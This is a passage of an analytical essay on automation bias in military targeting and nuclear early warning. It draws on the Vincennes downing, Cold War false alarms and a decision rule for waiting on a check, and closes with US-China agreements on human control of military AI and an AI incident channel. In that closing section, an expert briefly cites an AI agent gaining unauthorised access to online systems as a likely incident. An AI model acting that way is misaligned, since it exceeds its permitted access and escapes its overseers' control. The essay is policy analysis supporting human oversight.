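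The results may not carry over to combat. Participants worked alone on a survey, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a real alert usually comes first and may influence what an officer sees in the picture. The advice was wrong half the time, while a real system might be right for weeks before making a serious mistake. These two differences could make automation bias worse in service, but officers may also have more time, and colleagues to consult. The experiment did not test errors of omission. It is good evidence that some people give up a correct answer on a machine's advice, but it does not give an error rate for a warship's crew.

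### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter and fired on it. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the identification.

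The official record does not support that version. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The system did collect accurate sensor data, including the aircraft's altitude, but crew members reported the opposite of what the data showed.

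The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The crew first labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then picked up a transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending this code. The operator had aimed the equipment at the airfield, and it did not follow moving aircraft automatically, so it may have picked up another plane's signal. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

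Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. The altitude reports he received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a member of the watch team said it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, when it was actually climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Three others on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish whether they had concluded this independently.

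Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the crew had misinterpreted the Aegis data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* relays a rival explanation, in which Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, but Aegis had given the airliner a different number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the answer he got described the jet. An airport's website is a weak source for such an important claim, and Crowe's review says the investigators could not explain the error. If the account is correct, telling the crew to trust the computer would not have helped, because its data was correct for the track number Rogers gave.

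Crowe thought that none of the crew's mistakes was decisive. Iranian fighters had flown without transponder codes that April, an attacker might choose a civilian air corridor, and a climbing aircraft could still attack. Each point is fair, but the signs should be weighed together. Suppose the airfield, the course and the unanswered radio warnings made an attack as likely as not. If an attacker was half as likely as an airliner to send no military code, half as likely to be in the corridor and a third as likely to keep climbing, the odds of an attack would fall to 1 to 12, or about 8%. These numbers are invented and the signs may not be independent, but correct information could have made an attack seem much less likely.

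Rogers also had good reason to fear missing a real attack, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* the year before, killing 37 sailors. Crowe concluded that Rogers had no other prudent course. But if correct information about the code, the corridor and the altitude would not have stopped the launch, the crew's attempts to identify the aircraft could hardly have affected the decision.

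### Steps to take before acting on an alert

A reviewer with an alert about the *Marta* could work through these steps:

| Step | Question | Answer for the *Marta* |
|---|---|---|
| See the raw evidence | What is in the image itself? | One blurred hull and no small boat |
| Ask its age | When did anyone last observe this? | The image is recent, but jamming blocked the transponder for forty minutes |
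| Seek independent confirmation | Who can check without the same data or model? | The port authority, which is expecting a grain carrier |
| State a harmless explanation | Why might an innocent ship do this? | The grain terminal lies on the same course as the naval base |
| Choose a reversible step | What can we do now and still undo? | Send a patrol aircraft and keep tracking the ship |

Independent confirmation of an alert has the best experimental support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation-bias research which found that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so a computer-generated explanation is a poor substitute for the satellite image. Most of this research did not involve military alerts.

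The evidence for looking at raw data is only indirect. Everyone in the aircraft experiments saw the picture and answered before seeing the advice, so the results do not show how much the picture helped or whether answering first did. Answering first is still worth trying with alerts, by having a second reviewer describe the image before seeing the label.

In psychology experiments, people judged evidence more fairly when they had to consider the opposite conclusion. This supports asking for a harmless explanation of an alert, which is most useful if it leads to something the reviewer can check. If the *Marta* is a grain carrier, for example, the port should have a booking for it.

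The other two steps are based on reasoning and past cases rather than experiments. Asking how old the evidence was could have drawn attention to the old imagery of the school in Minab. Taking reversible actions gives a late check a chance to prevent a mistake, as when officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after aircraft had taken off. Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure on military crews. An army could do so by randomly assigning crews in an exercise to use it or not, then comparing how many false alarms they caught, how many real threats they missed and how long they took.

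The procedure has to fit the time available. The *Marta* may be hours from the naval base, long enough for every step. The aircraft approaching the *Vincennes* was covering five or six miles a minute, so it would have come about three miles closer during a 30-second check. Even so, someone could have compared two altitude readings ten seconds apart. Rogers could also have asked the crew of the nearby USS *Sides*, which was under his command. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* states that the crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. That source is also weak, but asking them would have been sensible whatever they answered.

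Crowe recommended changes that would make such checks faster. He wanted the main screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially those that change the picture just before the captain fires. When a crew has only a few seconds, its commanders must decide beforehand which signs justify firing and practise recognising them.

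### What the law requires

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state.

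Commanders can use an alert as part of verifying a target. The ICRC accepts that they may use computer analysis and says it may help them consider more of the available information. But it says that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to satisfy their obligations. A commander who has a recent photograph should therefore look at it, even when the system gives a high score.

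"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military circumstances, which leads to disputes about speed. Suppose staff can properly review 100 targets a day and the software proposes 1,000. A commander might argue that only a few minutes were available per target. Critics can reply that the commander could have attacked fewer targets or assigned more reviewers. That reply is strong when the target is a building that will still be there next week, but much weaker when an aircraft may attack within five minutes.

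Under the treaty, a person must also be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Likewise, an attacker who doubts whether a school, house or other normally civilian building is in military use must presume that it is not. But these rules protect people only if someone notices the doubt. A database entry labeled "naval building", with no date for the evidence behind it, can make an uncertain target look certain. Applying the presumption therefore includes checking how old the evidence is.

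Lawyers disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack, because the treaty gives no percentage. When Britain ratified it, the government said that the presumption that people are civilians applied only when substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the available information, and that it did not override the commander's duty to protect troops. The Pentagon long denied in its law of war manual that any general presumption of civilian status existed. In a 2023 revision, it told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, but it did not specify how strong that information has to be.

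Those who favour a looser standard point out that certainty is rare in combat and that soldiers who wait for it may die. The argument for a stricter standard is that small doubts about each person add up to many deaths when software repeats the decision across a long target list. If an army attacks 1,000 people, each with a 95% chance of being a fighter, about 50 of them will be civilians. If the chance is 80%, about 200 will be.

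It seems reasonable to require more certainty when waiting is less dangerous or a mistake would do more harm. An approaching aircraft may leave no time for another check, but there is usually time when a suspected militant is asleep at home with his family. Even if 90% of the names on a list are correct, a commander has reason to doubt each one until someone has examined the evidence about that person.

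### Who answers for an error

A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, whatever software they used. Holding a state to account can take years. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

The ICRC says that responsibility rests with the people who decide on attacks and with their superiors, and that nobody can transfer it to a machine. It also warns that the way these systems work may make individual criminal responsibility difficult to enforce.

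Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. An officer who honestly mistakes a grain carrier for a warship will usually lack that intent. Lawyers disagree about an officer who knows that a system is unreliable and fires anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough, but the International Criminal Court's statute appears narrower. Carelessness may still break military rules, and armed forces can punish it without a war crimes trial.

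The officer who approved the attack may not be the person most at fault. Kahn and colleagues point out that personnel may be following standing procedures that call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the error comes from senior officers' decisions, not the operator's automation bias. Commanders can be criminally liable for failing to prevent crimes they should have known about, but normally only if a subordinate committed a crime. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, this liability may not apply.

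Some critics call this a responsibility gap. Others reply that the law has never treated every mistaken killing in war as a crime, and that AI does not change this. The *Vincennes* case supports their point that the problem is older than machine learning. The US Department of Defense record describes several errors by the crew, but Crowe found no culpable conduct on board and placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered one officer's censure withdrawn.

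AI spreads the decision among more people, including engineers, testers and the officers who set thresholds. Armed forces can keep responsibility clear by recording who accepted the error rate, who set the threshold, who decided how many people would review the alerts and who approved each attack. If a list of alerts needs 63 reviewers and a commander assigns five, investigators can ask that commander why, as well as questioning the officer who had two minutes to look at the target.

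## Responding to a possible attack in a crisis between states

If a navy attacked a rival state by mistake, that state might fire back, whereas a shipping company would not if the navy mistakenly sank its grain carrier. The rival state may start preparing to fire as soon as it sees the navy getting ready to attack.

In a crisis each side already expects an attack, so weaker evidence is enough to convince it that one has begun. Delay may be dangerous, because an enemy can easily destroy bombers on a runway. States usually protect their bombers by moving them and getting them ready to fly, but they would do the same before attacking. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 of a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side may strike because it thinks the other is about to, although neither wants a war.

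### How a false alarm can seem to confirm itself

Suppose two rival states, Norland and Veska, each put the chance of an attack by the other this week at 2%. Veska sends fuel trucks to a missile base for a routine exercise, and Norland's warning software flags them as preparation for a launch. The software raises this alarm before 80% of real attacks and in 5% of weeks without one, so by Bayes' rule the chance of an attack rises to about 25%. Norland's leaders scatter their bombers among several airfields so that one strike cannot destroy them all, but they do not attack.

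Veska's staff know that their own trucks are harmless, so they see no innocent reason for Norland to move its bombers. They believe that Norland would scatter its bombers before 90% of attacks and in 5% of ordinary weeks, so the move raises their own estimate of the chance of an attack to 27%. Veska drives its missile launchers out of their garages and hides them in a forest.

Norland's software now detects the launchers and raises a second alarm. If launchers leave their garages eight times as often before an attack as in an ordinary week, Norland's estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 25% to 72%. But an ordinary week is the wrong comparison, because Veska would have hidden its launchers after seeing the bombers scatter whether or not it planned to attack. The launchers' movement is therefore very weak evidence, and the estimate should have stayed near 25%.

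The launchers really had moved, so a better image classifier would not have prevented the second error. Norland's staff needed to ask whether Veska was reacting to them, but the analysts who handle such alarms may not know what their own bombers are doing. Real rivals also have diplomats, spies and published exercise schedules, any of which could stop the exchange after one round.

### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

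On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack because test data had entered the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the error to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, while the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, attributes it to routine testing of an overloaded computer.

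A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps ten minutes. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and established within about six minutes that the attack was not real.

According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. and told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski later said he was one minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned of the error. Gizmodo adds that he had wanted confirmation first, and then learned that no other warning system showed an attack. A 1980 Senate report puts the November alarm in mid-morning, Washington time, so the 3 a.m. call may belong to the night-time alarm of the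 following June.

Accounts of the military response also conflict. Global Issues reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But a declassified memo from the National Security Archive, apparently about this incident, records that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Fighters and the aircraft that serves as an emergency command post did take off. The memo is better evidence because officials wrote it for their superiors soon afterwards, although they had a reason to make the response sound restrained.

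The same memo claims that new limits on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, a simulation at a new radar site produced a target that passed for a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's memo *False Events* (1980). The site was not yet in service, so NORAD did not treat the target as a valid warning.

A hardware fault caused the next serious alarm. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The command ordered bomber crews to start their engines and alerted the launch officers for 1,000 missiles. A submarine attack might have left about ten minutes to assess the attack, decide and respond. After three minutes, NORAD's duty officers concluded that the alarm was false, because the satellites and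 radars had detected no launch.

On 6 June the computers produced almost the same warning again. Some bomber crews started their engines, but officers contained the alarm before it led to another high-level conference call, according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Engineers traced both alarms to a failing chip in a communications device. To show that the line was working, the device constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip sometimes replaced a 0 with a 2.

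### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite centre, had only minutes to advise his superiors. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad.

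Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would not yet have risen far enough for the radars to detect them. It became strong evidence some minutes later, when the radars still detected nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

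Petrov stopped a false warning from going up the chain of command as a real one, though he later said he had been about 50% confident that it was false. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence, because he did not control any missiles and his superiors would have had further decisions to make. Much of the public account also depends on interviews he gave years later.

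### What carries over to AI

None of these systems used machine learning. The false alarms came from test data, a broken chip and a satellite that registered sunlight as a rocket's flame, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a modern classifier will fail.

Some practical lessons from Cold War false alarms carry over to AI. In 1979 several command posts displayed the same false attack, but they had all received it from NORAD, so their agreement did not confirm it. Officers caught the error because they could check the sensors directly. A commander may not be able to do that if software has already combined the sensor data into one track. In June 1980 the displayed count jumped from 2 missiles to 200, which was a clue that something was wrong. A language model asked to summarise the display might write only "about 200 missiles" and leave out the jump.

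People disagree about how reassuring this history is. Defense Secretary Harold Brown advised Carter to expect another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about such alarms. Brown was right about the next few years, but four serious false warnings, all caught by people, are a very small sample. By the method used earlier for trials with no failures, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Staff also dismissed many less serious alarms, which is some evidence that the real rate was much lower, although those alarms were easier to dismiss.

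### A rule for waiting

A leader who receives a warning can act at once or wait for a check. Let p be the chance that the attack is real and q the chance that the check exposes the alarm if it is false. M is the cost of acting wrongly, and L is the cost of the delay if the attack is real. Waiting helps only when the alarm is false and the check exposes it, so its expected benefit is (1 − p) × q × M. Its expected cost is p × L. The leader should wait if

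(1 − p) × q × M > p × L

which rearranges to

p < (q × M) / (q × M + L)

If q is 0.9, M is 100 and L is 20, the right-hand side is 90 / 110, so waiting is better until the chance of a real attack reaches about 82%. On these figures Petrov, with an estimate of 50%, should have waited, and so should Norland, even with its mistaken estimate of 72%.

The rule assumes that the leader will act after the wait unless the check shows that the alarm is false. It also assumes that the check ends while a response is still possible, that it never leads the leader to dismiss a real attack, and that waiting does no harm if the alarm is false. Finally, it assumes that M and L can be measured on the same scale, which is the hardest assumption to defend when M is a nuclear war that began by mistake.

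The answer depends heavily on the quality of the check and the cost of delay. M is 100 in every row:

| Chance that the check exposes a false alarm (q) | Cost of delay (L) | Wait while p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 900 | 9% |

The last row describes a government that expects to lose all its weapons if it waits, so it would act even on a warning that is probably false. A government with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate later, so its L is much smaller. Governments determine L years before any alarm, when they decide which weapons to buy and where to keep them.

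A check can also dismiss a real attack. Suppose it dismisses 5% of real attacks, with a further loss of 400 each time. The expected loss from waiting during a real attack then rises by 20, and the limit falls from 82% to 69%.

Leaders have to repeat the calculation as time passes. Suppose Norland first puts the chance of an attack at 25%, and a check then finds nothing wrong with the warning. The check would have exposed 90% of false alarms, so the odds of an attack rise tenfold and the chance becomes 77%. If a second independent check is available and the harm from delay, L, is still 20, Norland should wait again under the rule. If L has doubled to 40, the limit is 69% and Norland should act.

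The rule also applies to actions other than firing, such as moving the president to a shelter. For that action, M might be 1 instead of 100, and under the rule it is better to move the president immediately once p passes about 4%. The same warning can therefore justify moving the president now while holding off on a launch.

### Does AI give leaders more time?

Software that analyses sensor data faster leaves more of the half hour for checking a warning. If it cut the analysis from eight minutes to two, leaders would have six more minutes to call a radar station. Kahn and colleagues note that Maven reportedly saved senior commanders far more time than that in the war with Iran. AI might also catch false alarms. In June 1980, a program that compared the displays with the raw satellite data could have flagged the mismatch within seconds.

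Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, accepts several of these benefits, including better early warning, more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces and better tools for verifying arms control. But he thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits. He offers no measurements to support this judgement, but he is an experienced officer who led Project Maven and has no obvious reason to understate the value of military AI.

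Commanders may use the saved minutes to act sooner. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). If Norland can now attack six minutes sooner, Veska has six fewer minutes to check its own alarms, and both may end up with no more time than before.

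AI could also make delay more dangerous. Shanahan's example is software that reliably finds submarines and mobile missile launchers, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. Even if the software did not work, a country that feared losing these weapons might conclude that L had risen from 20 to 100, which would lower the limit for waiting from 82% to 47%.

Extra time helps leaders little if their information is false. Automation bias may be worse under the stress of a crisis, and Shanahan expects adversaries to exploit it with faked audio or video of political leaders. Liao expects fatal AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces a change, but concedes that there are still few concrete scenarios of how such a mistake would start or escalate a war. The language-model wargames described earlier do not provide such scenarios, because their models played the leaders instead of advising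 human ones.

Neither side of this argument has much evidence, since no nuclear-armed state has published a comparison of how its warning staff perform with and without AI. The benefit is most believable where written procedures reserve the minutes AI saves for a specific check. Without such a rule, a commander under pressure has good reason to use those minutes for something else.

### Conventional systems that feed nuclear decisions

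As of September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system, but he thought AI was almost certain to influence such systems indirectly. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks also contribute to the information leaders see.

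Suppose an image classifier in a conventional headquarters mistakes a convoy of tankers for mobile missile launchers. An analyst's chatbot then writes that the enemy "appears to be dispersing its nuclear forces", and the sentence reaches the president's morning briefing. That evening, an early-warning radar with no AI in it reports a possible launch. If such a report is ten times as likely during an attack as otherwise, a president who had put the chance of an attack at 1% before the report would now put it at 9%, while one whose estimate had been raised to 20% by the briefing would now put it at 71%.

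A government could face this problem even if its nuclear warning system contained no AI. The president would probably not know that a classifier and a chatbot had contributed to the 20%, just as the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship did not seem to know where the claim about its cargo came from.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear plans. He also wants studies that map how conventional systems influence nuclear decisions, followed by exercises, and prohibitions where the combined effect is too dangerous. Disclosure is easy and could begin at once. Mapping is much harder, and Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

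### Independent sensors and reversible steps

Checking an alarm against an independent sensor raises q, the chance that a check exposes a false alarm. Satellites that detect a rocket's heat and radars that detect the missile work on different physical principles, so sunlight reflected off a cloud should not trigger both. But a radar may detect a missile only several minutes after a satellite detects its launch, and an attack from a nearby submarine leaves few minutes to wait. Each sensor's data should also reach the warning staff separately, before any AI combines them, because one faulty model could corrupt both.

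Reversible steps reduce M. In June 1980 bomber crews could switch off their engines, but nobody can recall a launched missile. A step that one side can easily undo may still alarm the other, as Norland's bombers did. Moving leaders to a shelter or calling extra staff to a warning centre protects a country without bringing any weapon closer to its rival. If commanders need to move bombers, they can limit how many and set a time for their return.

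The quieter response on 6 June 1980 may show that officers had learned from the alarm three days earlier. It was also risky, because a real attack that day would have looked like the same fault.

### Hotlines

Norland could ask Veska what the fuel trucks were for. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link for such questions in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A denial is poor evidence by itself, because a state about to attack would deny it too. Veska's answer becomes useful if Norland can check it. For example, if Veska says the trucks will leave by noon, Norland can use a satellite to see whether they do.

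A state can also use a hotline to warn its rival about a mistake it has made itself. Norland might tell Veska that its software had raised a false alarm, that 12 bombers had moved as a result and that all would be back by evening. Veska would then have an innocent explanation for the bombers and could test it by checking whether they returned on time. Norland may hesitate to send the message because it reveals a flaw in its warning system.

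Calling the other government also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments sometimes refuse contact as a protest, and are most likely to do so in a crisis.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding and includes no means of verification. In principle it rules out the simplest danger, a machine that launches by itself, but it still allows a person to order a launch because of a false warning.

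In a 2022 United Nations paper, the United States, Britain and France used broader wording, promising human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover a classifier that labels missile launchers, although the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan notes that the draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version did not.

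President Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. According to the White House account reported in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses the term "AI".

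The larger uncertainty is what counts as an incident. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different examples. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

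A false alarm from a decision-support system might fit none of these descriptions. When Norland's software marked the fuel trucks as a threat, it had not broken into any system or harmed anyone, but a message to Veska would have helped most at that point. The two governments could add a category for AI errors that cause either side to move its forces or put them on alert.

An article by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for a shared definition of "major risk", agreed deadlines for reporting, and consequences for a side that does not report (republished in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents to it.

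US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

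Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He also described a narrower promise in the interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Shooting down a single aircraft could require human involvement under the broader promise but not the narrower one.

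China's public account is vaguer still. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how human control would work. An officer who approved a target after 20 seconds would therefore arguably satisfy the promise. The promise covers more kinds of decision than the 2024 statement, but the public evidence for it is weaker.

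The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that meeting settled who will run the channel or what they must report. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and officials prepared the next one through the two countries' trade talks. This arrangement may suit a warning about a runaway commercial model, but finance officials are the wrong people to receive an urgent message about bombers. The channel needs a direct connection to both military commands, with technical staff on duty at all hours. Both sides should also practise using it, with messages that cannot be mistaken for real ones, because test data caused the false alarm of 1979.
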